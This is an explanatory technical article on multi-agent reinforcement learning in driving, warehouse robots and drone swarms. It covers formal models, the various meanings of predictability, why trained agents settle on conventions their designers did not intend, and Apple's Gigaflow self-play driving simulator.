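# Predictability and safety of multi-agent reinforcement learning in driving, warehouses and drone swarms

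## What multi-agent reinforcement learning is and what predictability means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its aim as finding optimal decision policies for two or more interacting artificial agents. Engineers study it for self-driving cars, warehouse robots and drones because these machines can meet one another in far more situations than anyone could write rules for. The designers choose what to reward, but the agents learn during training how to divide work and right of way, and the result may differ from what the designers intended.

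Two robots might meet in a warehouse aisle that is wide enough for only one. One is carrying a shelf east to a packing station, and the other is carrying a shelf west to a different station. Halfway along the aisle is a short side bay where one robot can wait while the other passes. The operator trained both robots in simulation and rewarded them only for quick deliveries. Nobody wrote a rule about which robot gives way. The eastbound robot may pull into the bay, the westbound one may, or both may stop and block each other.

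Müller's doctoral thesis on warehouse traffic, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), uses almost exactly this layout as a test case. Each robot is an agent, one decision-maker in the group. At every step it stays put or moves one cell up, right, down or left. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into one of these actions. The reward is a number the simulator gives when robots reach their goals. An episode is one run, which ends when all robots are on their goals or after 100 steps. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policies so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

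The joint policy is the combination of all the agents' policies, and it determines whether the aisle clears. For example, the rule "pull into the bay when someone is coming" works if only one robot follows it but fails if both do.

### The formal model

The standard model for a team with one common reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent picks its own action (decentralised), and no agent sees the whole situation (partially observable). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by nine components, written here as ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

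| Symbol | Meaning | In the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | the two robots |
| S | the possible states, with probabilities for the starting state | where both robots and both shelves are |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | stay, up, right, down, left |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that the joint action a turns state s into s′ | a robot usually advances one cell, but its wheels may slip |
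| R(s, a) | the reward that the whole team receives | 1 for each delivery, whichever robot makes it |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | the cells around robot i, its own position and its goal |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of the joint observation o after action a has led to s′ | a sensor may miss a robot behind a shelf |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 100 |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | a late delivery counts for less than an early one |

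At each step, all agents act at once, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives a single number as its reward. Research simulators can be simple. In the multi-robot warehouse of *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each robot sees the three-by-three square of cells around it, and delivering a requested shelf to its destination earns a reward of 1.

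Because a robot sees so little, its best action may depend on what it saw earlier. If it watched another robot enter the far end of the aisle, it should still take account of that robot after a shelf has blocked the view. A local policy πᵢ therefore maps the agent's whole history of observations and actions, hᵢ, to an action, and the joint policy π is the collection ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩. Training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return:

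J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

The discount γ makes the return higher when robots deliver quickly. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 1 counts for 0.82 after 20 steps and for 0.55 after 60. Suppose one robot delivers at step 20 and the other, having waited in the bay, at step 24. The return is about 1.60 whichever robot waited. If the site's traffic plan gives eastbound robots priority, R does not reflect it.

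There are also too many joint policies to check by hand. Suppose each of the two robots has five actions and two possible observations, "clear" and "someone ahead". Over three steps, a robot can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, which makes 5⁷ = 78,125 policies for one robot and about 6.1 billion for the pair. A fourth step raises the pair's total to roughly 9 × 10²⁰. Practical algorithms sample this space to find a good solution, which may not be the best. Amato knows of none that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy when agents see only part of the state.

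A common reward is a poor assumption for cars that belong to different people. If each agent has its own reward function Rᵢ, the model becomes a Markov game, or a partially observable stochastic game if agents see only part of the state. The Dec-POMDP is the special case of the latter in which all the Rᵢ are the same. *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a warehouse with separate rewards, where the robot that delivers a shelf receives 0.5 and the other receives 0.125. With those figures and the delivery times above, the robot that goes first in the aisle earns 0.507 and the one that waits earns 0.495. Each robot therefore earns slightly more if the other waits, a conflict that did not exist under the common reward. "The best joint policy" is also no longer well defined, since a change can raise one agent's return and lower another's.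 Researchers instead look for an equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone.

### How the agents learn

Most work lets each agent act on its own because central control is hard to scale. One controller could in principle observe everything and command every robot, but it would need fast and reliable communication with all of them. It would also face almost 9.8 million joint actions at every step with only ten robots and five actions each. Training schemes differ in what information the learning algorithm may use and in who the other agents are.

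In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its surroundings. With independent Q-learning, for example, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the return it can expect from action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ],

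where hᵢ′ is the new history and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The reward r depends on what every agent did, yet the formula has no term for the others. If the westbound robot tends to hesitate early in training, the eastbound robot learns that driving straight in pays. But the westbound robot is learning too. Once it stops hesitating, the eastbound robot's estimates describe a partner that no longer exists. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and Amato notes that it can keep independent Q-learning from ever converging, although the method sometimes performs well all the same.

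Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common scheme. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. One method approximates the value of a joint action by a sum, Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), so that each agent can later choose the action that maximises its own term. Another trains a central critic, a network that evaluates the team's joint behaviour during training and is not used in deployment. Developers often give all agents the same network, and the agents still act differently because they observe different things. Amato reports that, despite the extra information, methods with a central critic often do about as well as methods that train each agent independently, and sometimes worse.

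Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, characterise self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In the aisle, one policy would drive both robots, so each update would change the learner and its partner together. Self-play is attractive for driving because the policy under training supplies the traffic, so a developer needs no separate model of other road users. But a policy trained only with itself has had no training with a person on a pallet truck or another company's robots. Self-play can be combined with either of the other schemes, since it concerns the choice of partners and not the information the algorithm uses.

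### Four meanings of "predictable"

A promise that a trained group will behave predictably can mean at least four things.

Bounded behaviour means that the system provably stays out of defined unsafe states, under stated assumptions about, for instance, braking and sensor delay. In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define safety using a set C of joint states. The group is safe if every run that starts in C stays in C. For collisions, C contains the states in which every pair of robots is more than some distance r apart, ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > r. Safety, where "something bad never happens", differs from what Garg and colleagues call liveness, where something good eventually happens. Two robots that stand facing each other forever, more than r apart, still satisfy the distance condition. In Müller's experiments the software blocks any move that would cause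 a collision, but the robots can still reach a deadlock, where every agent is safe but none can make progress.

A known failure rate is a measured frequency with a stated confidence level. For example, a test might show fewer than one collision per million aisle crossings, at 95 per cent confidence, in the kind of traffic it covered. Measuring this rate doesn't require understanding the policy. An insurer could use the figure, but a warehouse worker about to step into the aisle could not use it to predict what the robot in front of her will do next.

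The worker in the aisle needs legibility, which means that people nearby or in charge can anticipate what the agents will do. Robotics researchers divide this further, using a distinction that *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) credits to Dragan and colleagues. In their narrower terms, motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects, and legible if it makes the robot's goal easy to infer before the motion is complete. The two can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot that reaches for one of two adjacent targets. People expect a straight path, but it leaves them unsure of the target, whereas an early curve to one side is less efficient but makes the target clear. The usual measure of legibility in this narrow sense averages, over the whole movement, the probability that an observer would assign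 to the true goal, with extra weight on the early moments. In traffic, it may be more useful to reveal something other than the destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots whose motion reveals their goal with robots whose motion reveals the side on which they will pass. Legibility in the broad sense includes both of these as well as predictable motion, and the worker needs whichever lets her anticipate the robot in time.

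Conformity means that the group keeps to the roles, routes, priorities and rules that its designers intended. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related idea, "organizational fit", which is the degree to which a joint policy matches an organisation of roles and goals. The paper starts from the observation that trained agents can settle into stable, complementary patterns of behaviour, which are in effect roles that nobody assigned. Its method infers these roles from recorded runs, and a designer can then compare them with the intended ones.

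A system can have one of these properties without another. Warehouse robots may never collide and still ignore their assigned lanes, so staff find robots in lanes they expected to be empty. A fleet of cars may have a low crash rate but confuse other drivers with late merges and long pauses at clear junctions. Robots may also follow their lanes exactly and collide where two lanes cross, because the plan was bad. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that work close to people: a machine built to limit the force of contact may be hard to anticipate, and behaviour that people anticipate correctly can still involve harmful contact.

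A high return does not show that agents coordinate well. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compares teams trained with different algorithms on a simulated task in which agents choose jobs spread over a map. If several agents pick the same job, the closest one keeps it and the others lose their turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between pairs of algorithms on the same configuration, the average returns were within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of those 121, clashes over jobs caused at least twice as much forced idling in one team as in the other. Adding a penalty for clashes reduced their rate by 22 per cent for one algorithm and changed the return on the original task by less than 0.4 per cent.

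Their warehouse simulation shows that a single measure of coordination, such as the number of blocked moves, can also mislead. One team of four robots had hardly any blocked moves but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. A team trained with another algorithm had blocked moves about 14 times as often and made 2.7 deliveries. These are small simulated tasks, and the comparisons are between algorithms, not between repeated runs of one. The results are still good reason not to infer how a group coordinates from its return, the quantity that training maximises.

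Proposals for making such groups safe differ depending on which kind of predictability their proponents put first. Some developers would train at very large scale, test widely and rely on the measured results. Advocates of fixed limits would let the policy act freely within a safe region and have a separate component block or replace any action that could lead out of it. Designers who favour a prescribed structure would specify roles, routes and priorities in advance and let the agents learn only what these leave undecided. Others would keep a human in command, with the authority and practical means to direct or stop the group.

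## Why learning agents settle on arrangements their designers did not intend

A trained group of agents can depart from its designers' plan, partly because of what the reward leaves out and partly because of how the agents affect one another while they learn. At least six mechanisms can cause this. They often act together, but this section discusses them separately because more training removes some of them and has no effect on others.

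### A reward with no term for the structure

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars with a deliberately simple reward. A car received 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky control and for the distance still to go. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights or right of way. The researchers wanted to know whether road rules would emerge anyway, and they largely did. At a junction taken from a real street map, cars gave way to whichever car had arrived first about 85 per cent of the time.

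The cars kept to a rule more consistently when it was useful to them. A car alone at the junction did not need the signal, and cars trained in denser traffic ran it less often. In sparse traffic the cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, and they formed lanes only when there were more of them. Poor sensing had a similar effect to crowding. When Pal and colleagues randomly deleted 25 or 50 per cent of each car's laser readings, the cars followed lanes more consistently, although at 75 per cent the training went badly.

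Such a reward would not make cars stop at a red light on an empty street at night, even if the city wants them to. Pal and colleagues note that cars with better visibility might be able to cross safely on red, so a developer who fits better sensors and retrains the fleet could make it obey signals less.

Designers can write the intended structure into the reward, but penalties only discourage other behaviour and don't rule it out. *Z-Merge* (2025) takes this approach for vehicles joining a motorway. Its reward penalises lengthening a queue, changing lanes needlessly and sitting at the end of the acceleration lane, as well as collisions and coming within 1.2 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. Suppose a forbidden short cut lets a warehouse robot deliver in 20 steps and the planned route takes 30. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.818 by the short cut and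 0.740 by the planned route. If the discounted penalty is less than 0.078, the robot still gets more reward by taking the short cut. Even agents with assigned roles may abandon them for the same reason.

### Conventions that are equally good

Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or keep right. They pass if both keep to the same side, as each sees it, and block each other otherwise. With 10 points for passing, the payoffs are:

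| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 10 | 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0 | 10 |

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this game with abstract actions instead of sides of the road. Against a partner who chooses at random, either action is worth 5 on average, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one. Chance differences in early experience then give one agent a slight preference for, say, the left. That makes left slightly better for the other agent too, and the pair soon settles there. Across 100 trials with independent Q-learners, the pair settled on each convention about half the time.

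Now suppose two companies train their fleets separately. If a training run ends in "keep left" with probability p, the two fleets learn different conventions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is one half. If they do, every meeting between a car from one fleet and a car from the other goes wrong, although each fleet has a perfect record when tested with its own cars. A mismatch is more likely when there are more conventions to agree on. With five independent conventions, each equally likely to go either way, two fleets agree on all five with probability 1/32.

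In Pal and colleagues' simulation, traffic lights sent the cars one of three numbers. The cars were not told which number meant stop, so two policies could read the same light in opposite ways. The researchers had to watch the trained cars to work out which number each policy treated as red.

Software defaults can move p away from one half. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, found such a default in a simulated hunt on a grid. When moves were rated equally, some of their agents took the first on the list, which was a move to the right. These agents therefore tended to move the same way, a convention nobody had chosen. Two fleets with the same default might match more often than by chance, until one supplier changes it.

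The same kind of failure can occur when agents learn their conventions from examples. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, fine-tuned one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. When paired, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Without fine-tuning, they failed in 2 of 40.

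### Good outcomes that are costly to try for

In the keep-left game, both conventions are equally good, so the only danger is a mismatch. Agents can also settle on one outcome when another would be better for all of them. The standard example is Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game". Agent A chooses a column, agent B chooses a row, and both receive the number in the cell. The margins show each action's average payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

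| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b₀** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **b₁** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **b₂** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **A's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

One could think of a₀ and b₀ as two cars crossing a junction at speed through gaps in each other's traffic. The outcome is best if both do this, but they crash if one does it and the other does something incompatible. The actions a₂ and b₂ are the cautious ones, which never lead to a loss.

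Early in training both agents act more or less at random, so each learns the average reward for each of its own actions, shown in the margins. For A, the action that could yield 11 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, while a₂ averages (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67. B's averages also favour its cautious action, b₂. Both agents therefore move to (a₂, b₂), where the reward is 5.

The outcome then depends on how much the agents keep exploring. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners occasionally tried other actions. While A stayed with a₂, B found that b₁ gave a reward of 6. Once B had switched, A found that a₁ gave 7, and they stayed with that pair. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same move from the cautious action to the middle one and no further. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) ran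 50 trials per method with agents that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, and these agents settled on the actions that gave only 5. A likely reason appears in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), where a standard method of this type put a high probability on a poor choice after the first update and so had little chance of discovering anything else.

Agents receiving 7 can reach 11 only if both change their actions, because the payoff is −30 if only one of them switches to a₀ or b₀. Suppose B plays b₀ some of the time and b₁ otherwise. Then a₀ is A's best choice only if B plays b₀ more than 36/47 of the time, or about 77 per cent. Similarly, if A mixes a₀ and a₁, b₀ is B's best choice only if A plays a₀ more than about 73 per cent of the time, so neither agent has a reason to switch first.

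Heavier penalties make the problem worse. In a second game from the same paper, two risky combinations of actions each give a reward of 10, a safe combination gives 2, and mixing up the two risky ones gives a negative reward k. All other combinations give 0. With a partner who chooses at random, a risky action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one 2/3, so the safe action looks better when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that learners reached one of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew. A designer who raises the penalty for collisions might therefore get cars that wait for each other at a junction they could have shared.

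A central critic seems like the natural cure, since it can learn the whole table including the 11. Lyu and colleagues prove that in expectation it makes no difference. The critic puts a value on each *pair* of actions, but an agent can change only its own action. When the agent updates its policy, it averages the critic's values over whatever its partner might do:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

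The right-hand side is what a separate critic for agent i would have learned, so the expected update is the same with either critic. The proof assumes that both critics have finished learning. In the experiments, agents with either kind of critic ended at 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always found 11.

### Partners that change while they learn

The averages in the climbing game hold only while the partner acts at random, and a learning partner soon stops doing so. In the keep-left game, if B keeps left with probability q, keeping left is worth 10q to A and keeping right is worth 10(1 − q). If q is 0.3 when A forms its estimates, A correctly values left at 3 and right at 7. Once q rises to 0.7, the true values swap, and A's old estimates lead it to the wrong side.

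For agent i, the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action aᵢ at training time t is

Tᵢᵗ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) ∏ πⱼᵗ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do and the product over their policies. T describes the physical world and stays fixed. The policies πⱼᵗ change with every update, so the world as agent i experiences it changes too. This is the non-stationarity that can keep independent Q-learning from converging.

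Exploration also adds noise. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that if each of n agents makes a random move with probability ε, the probability that at least one does so at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, this is about 10 per cent for two agents, 40 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. A robot in a large fleet therefore almost never sees all the others follow their current policies. If it adapts to a random move as though the other robot had changed its policy, it disrupts the others' learning in turn.

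### Group size and density

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how these effects depend on group size and available space. Agents on a square grid all had to reach the same goal cell. The grid's side length, L, ranged from 8 to 32 cells, and the number of agents per cell, ρ, ranged from about 0.03 to 0.5. Groups ranged from 2 to 288 agents. For each of 19 combinations of L and ρ, Yamaguchi used a deep version of independent Q-learning to train the agents from scratch for up to 1,500 episodes, with 50 random seeds.

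Two measurements define the phases: the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and how much the agents' prediction errors fluctuated during training, as a sign of how quickly their surroundings were changing.

- In the coordinated phase, on small grids at low density, success was high and learning was stable.
- In the fragile phase, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down again.
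- In the jammed or disordered phase, on larger grids and at higher densities, success was close to zero.

At every grid size, success fell sharply towards zero as density rose. At a fixed density, it also fell as the grid grew, so a less crowded floor isn't necessarily an easier one. The 16 agents on a grid with L = 16 and ρ = 0.0625 quickly learned to coordinate, while the coordination of the 18 agents on a grid with L = 24 and half that density kept collapsing and recovering.

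These boundaries may depend partly on how the experiment was set up. A test counts as a success only if every agent arrives, which becomes less likely as the group grows. If each agent independently succeeded 99 per cent of the time, a pair would pass 98 per cent of tests and a group of 288 only 6 per cent. The larger groups also had the same number of training episodes as the small ones, so some of them may not have finished learning. All the agents headed for a single goal, which guarantees a crowd around it, whereas a warehouse has many destinations. Yamaguchi had all the agents share one network, with a tag to identify each agent. Without the tags, the three phases disappeared and success no longer depended on density.

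Still, the study is a warning for anyone who plans to enlarge a fleet. A training method that works for a pilot group of ten robots may fail for a hundred, and the change from success to failure can be abrupt. Moving the same number of robots to a bigger building also calls for new tests. Yamaguchi did not test adding robots to a group that has already finished training. That could be harder still, since the existing robots would have learned in conditions that no longer hold.

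### Rewards that hide who contributed

When a team of agents receives one common reward, an agent cannot tell how much its own actions contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A robot that stands still while another robot delivers a shelf receives the same reward, so training can reinforce standing still. If the idle robot then moves and blocks another, the team's reward falls, and the robot learns to avoid moving.

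The problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose that each robot, when it works, completes a delivery in half of all runs, independently of the others. One robot tries to learn from the team's total whether working is better than idling. Working adds half a delivery per run on average, but random variation in the other robots' deliveries obscures this difference. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the robot needs about 4(2n − 1) runs of each choice in a team of n, which is 12 runs in a team of two and about 800 in a team of a hundred.

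Collisions raise the same difficulty. Pal and colleagues gave both cars in a crash the same penalty, regardless of which was responsible. A car hit from behind therefore learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time, even if it was waiting properly at a red light.

Rewarding each agent only for its own deliveries makes the signal clearer but brings back the conflict of interest between the two robots in the aisle, since each gets more reward if the other waits. Matignon and colleagues describe an intended compromise in which each agent has a separate reward. This reward should rise only when the team's result improves, and it should respond more to the agent's own actions than to those of all the other agents.

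### What an agent cannot see

A policy can respond only to what the agent has observed, so a robot has to treat two different situations the same way if they look the same to it.

Suppose a robot at a blind corner receives a reward of 1 for going ahead if the aisle is clear, −30 if another robot is hidden there, because the two will jam, and 0 for waiting. Going ahead is better on average as long as the probability of a hidden robot is below 1/31, or about 3.2 per cent. If that probability is 2 per cent in training, the robot learns to drive straight round the corner. If the operator later doubles the traffic and the probability rises to 4 per cent, the trained robot still drives straight round, although it would now do better to wait.

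Agents may also develop signals to make up for what they cannot see. Pal and colleagues let each car send a one-bit message to the car behind it. The message tracked the sender's direction of travel more closely when the sensors were worse. This code is another arbitrary convention, and human drivers would have no way of knowing it.

Giving the critic the simulator's true state, including what lies behind the corner, is a common training shortcut that can make matters worse. Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic that uses only the true state can bias the agents' learning, and they advise against it in tasks where agents must actively gather information. Stopping to look around the corner is useful because of what the robot knows afterwards, but the true state of the warehouse is the same whether or not the robot has looked. A critic based on that state alone assigns the same value to an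 informed robot and an uninformed one, so it undervalues looking. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories.

### Whether learning centrally helps

Several of these problems arise because each agent learns about its own actions and not about joint actions. Atif and Atif tested whether a learner that covers the whole team coordinates better. They used a setting simple enough to store every value in a table, so that no neural network would complicate the comparison. Two predators chased two prey on a grid of 5×5 or 8×8 cells for 200,000 episodes, under six combinations of speed and stamina. Independent learners each kept a table for their own five actions. Central learners kept one table for the team's 25 joint actions and learned from the team's summed reward.

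Central learning made the agents worse as both predators and prey, on both grids. Centrally trained predators took up to 18 steps longer to catch prey, and centrally trained prey were caught up to 24 steps sooner. The centrally trained predators also did not coordinate more. A pair counted as coordinating only if it caught more together than each predator would with a random partner, and also surrounded prey or caught it jointly more often than random predators did. By this standard, there was almost no coordination on the small grid and none on the large one, however the predators were trained. On the small grid, predators often reached the same prey, but mostly from the same side.

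How the central learners used their table mattered more than having one. In the main experiment, each agent averaged the table's values over its partner's possible actions, which is the step that hides the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. In a variant, both agents carried out the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the time to capture by 42 per cent, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. It never helped on the large grid, where, in 80 to 94 per cent of the situations the team met, it had never tried the joint action with the highest value in its table.

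On the large grid, the agents had learned enough to beat random opponents throughout, but a programming default for choosing between equally rated moves determined which method came out ahead. With the usual code, games between independent learners ended sooner than games between central learners in five of the six settings. When Atif and Atif made both methods choose at random between equally rated moves, games between central learners ended sooner in five of the six.

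These results come from small payoff tables and teams of two, and a single predator could catch prey without help. Central learning might help more in a task that requires two agents. But together with Lyu and colleagues' proof, the results give little support to the idea that central training alone will produce the coordination a designer intends. Central *control* can produce it, as the single controller in the climbing game shows, but it needs constant communication, which most fleets are designed to do without.

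### Small simulations and machines in use

All of these experiments used payoff tables, grid worlds or simplified driving simulators. Pal and colleagues used maps of real junctions, but the cars were simulated and two-dimensional. None of the studies measured how often a working fleet departs from its plan for any of the six reasons.

Some of these findings generalise better than others. Three are mathematical results that hold wherever their assumptions do: agents are equally likely to settle on either of two equally good conventions, exploration noise grows with the number of agents, and central and separate critics are equivalent. The density at which coordination collapses and the 85 per cent respect for right of way come from one simulator and one training set-up, so there is no reason to expect the same figures on a warehouse floor.

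Hammond and colleagues describe multi-agent systems in use as rare and often highly controlled, citing automated warehouses as an example. That control removes some of the mechanisms that lead to unintended arrangements. An operator who owns every robot can install the same policy in all of them, which rules out a clash between separately learned conventions, and can keep the number of robots per aisle close to what it was in training. Nobody has this control on a public road, where other companies' cars run their own policies and traffic density changes by the hour.

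### What more training changes

More training helps most with noise. Each run makes it clearer how much a robot contributes to a delivery, provided that the idle robot still tries working sometimes and that its work does raise the team's reward. Partners whose behavior keeps changing can also become stable with more training. Claus and Boutilier prove that in simple repeated games with a common reward, independent Q-learners reach an equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, if they explore less over time and meet a few other conditions. They caution that this may take impractically long in complicated games.

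An equilibrium need not be the best one, however. In the climbing game, one equilibrium is worth 7 and the best is worth 11. As agents explore less, they become less likely to leave the worse equilibrium together. Matignon and colleagues tuned plain Q-learning as well as they could, but it still reached 11 in only 16 per cent of trials. A different learning rule, which has each agent ignore bad outcomes on the assumption that its partner will eventually learn to play its part, reached 11 in every trial. But this rule works poorly when bad outcomes are due to chance. In a version of the game where the cell worth 7 gave one of two payoffs at random, it found the best outcome in 7 per cent of trials. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* also gets agents to 11 by changing the learning rule rather than training for longer.

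More training of the same kind cannot fix the problems caused by the remaining mechanisms. Longer training makes a fleet more settled in its own convention but no more likely to match another fleet's, so the fleets have to train together or follow an agreed rule. More practice can teach a robot to make better use of what it remembers, but it cannot reveal what was behind the shelf. If the reward has no term for the intended structure, more training makes the group better at earning that reward, including through shortcuts the designers forgot to penalize.

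## The case for training at scale and trusting test results

Supporters of this view argue that traffic is too varied to cover with hand-written rules. A designer can write a rule for a four-way stop, but not for every combination of a closed lane, a lorry that cannot turn tightly and a driver looking at his phone. Agents in self-play can practise on such cases without anyone listing them.

The result should then be judged by its behaviour, as an examiner judges a learner driver by watching them drive. A hand-written rulebook needs the same scrutiny, since the people who write it can overlook cases too. Even a formal proof rests on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other road users that someone has to test. Of the four kinds of predictability, this approach is meant to provide a known failure rate.

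The strongest evidence for training at scale and trusting test results comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in Gigaflow without recordings of human drivers.

### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

A single policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation. The system has six million parameters, half in the policy and half in a critic used only during training. Each simulated world is a street map with up to 150 road users. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors eight basic maps into 128 variants, and runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors.

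A full training run covers a trillion state transitions, each moving one road user forward by 0.3 seconds. The run takes under ten days and amounts to 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of driving. At the reported rate of less than $5 per million km, it costs less than $8,000.

At each step an agent observes its own motion, the nearby road layout and signals, and up to 20 of the nearest road users within 200 metres. It receives their positions, headings, speeds and sizes, but not their accelerations or destinations. It then picks one of 12 combinations of changes to its forward and sideways acceleration.

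The reward is more detailed than the one Pal and colleagues used. Agents gain reward by reaching waypoints and staying centred in their lane, and lose it by colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly or crossing a stop line on red. No term covers who should give way when lanes merge, but the agents still learned to merge in turn, clear some gridlocks and make multi-point turns when an accident blocked the road.

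Training at scale still required some design work. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds during training, because running a long red light might otherwise be worthwhile for an agent that discounts later rewards.

### Why random driving styles should help with strangers

A policy trained only with identical, polite copies of itself could come to depend on their politeness. To prevent this, the simulator gives each agent a new driving style c at the start of every episode. The style includes the agent's reward weights, size and vehicle dynamics. The weight on collisions ranges from 0 to 3, for instance, and the weight on red lights from 0 to 1, so some agents drive very carefully and others readily run red lights. Each agent knows its own style but not the reward weights or dynamics of anyone else. For an agent with style c, training therefore tries to raise

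J(π, c) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R_c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R_c is the reward under that style's weights and the average runs over the styles of all the other agents. An action scores well only if it works across the whole mixture.

Suppose a car at a junction without signals gains a reward of 0.1 by going first and loses 4 if it crashes. The loss of 4 is Gigaflow's penalty for the most careful drivers at 36 km/h. Let p be the probability that the other car fails to give way. Going first increases the car's reward on average if 0.1(1 − p) is greater than 4p, which means p must be below about 2.4 per cent. Among copies that always give way, p is zero, and the car learns to go without checking.

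If 10 per cent of other drivers don't give way, the car does better when it watches how they approach. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers who will give way approach slowly, compared with 5 per cent of those who won't. When the other car is slow, p, the chance that it won't give way, falls to about 0.6 per cent, and going first is the better choice. When it is fast, p rises to about 68 per cent, and waiting is better. The policy learns to respond to what the other car is doing, which should also work with drivers from outside the training run.

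Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added some faulty drivers. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake hard for no reason. The affected agents have no information about their own fault, so their earlier driving shows no sign of it.

The randomisation prepares a policy for unfamiliar agents that behave like those in the training mixture. Behaviour outside the sampled range does not count towards the average. All the styles also come from one network trained in one run, so the policy never trains alongside an agent that lacks the habits they share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce effective but alien driving conventions, which they try to prevent by adding a little human driving data.

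### Learning to merge

One Gigaflow test shows coordination developing during training. An obstruction closes all but one lane of a wide road, and the cars, all running the same policy, have to merge into the open lane. The researchers ran 100 trials at each of several stages of training.

| State transitions so far | What the cars do |
|---|---|
| 10⁸ | leave their lanes and crash |
| 10⁹ | avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
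| 5 × 10⁹ | begin to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10¹⁰ | sometimes merge from the leftmost lane, but not reliably |
| 10¹¹ | all get through without incident |

The last stage corresponds to about 90 million km of driving. A harder test, in which road closures force three streams of traffic to merge into one without signals, took ten times as many transitions before every car got through reliably.

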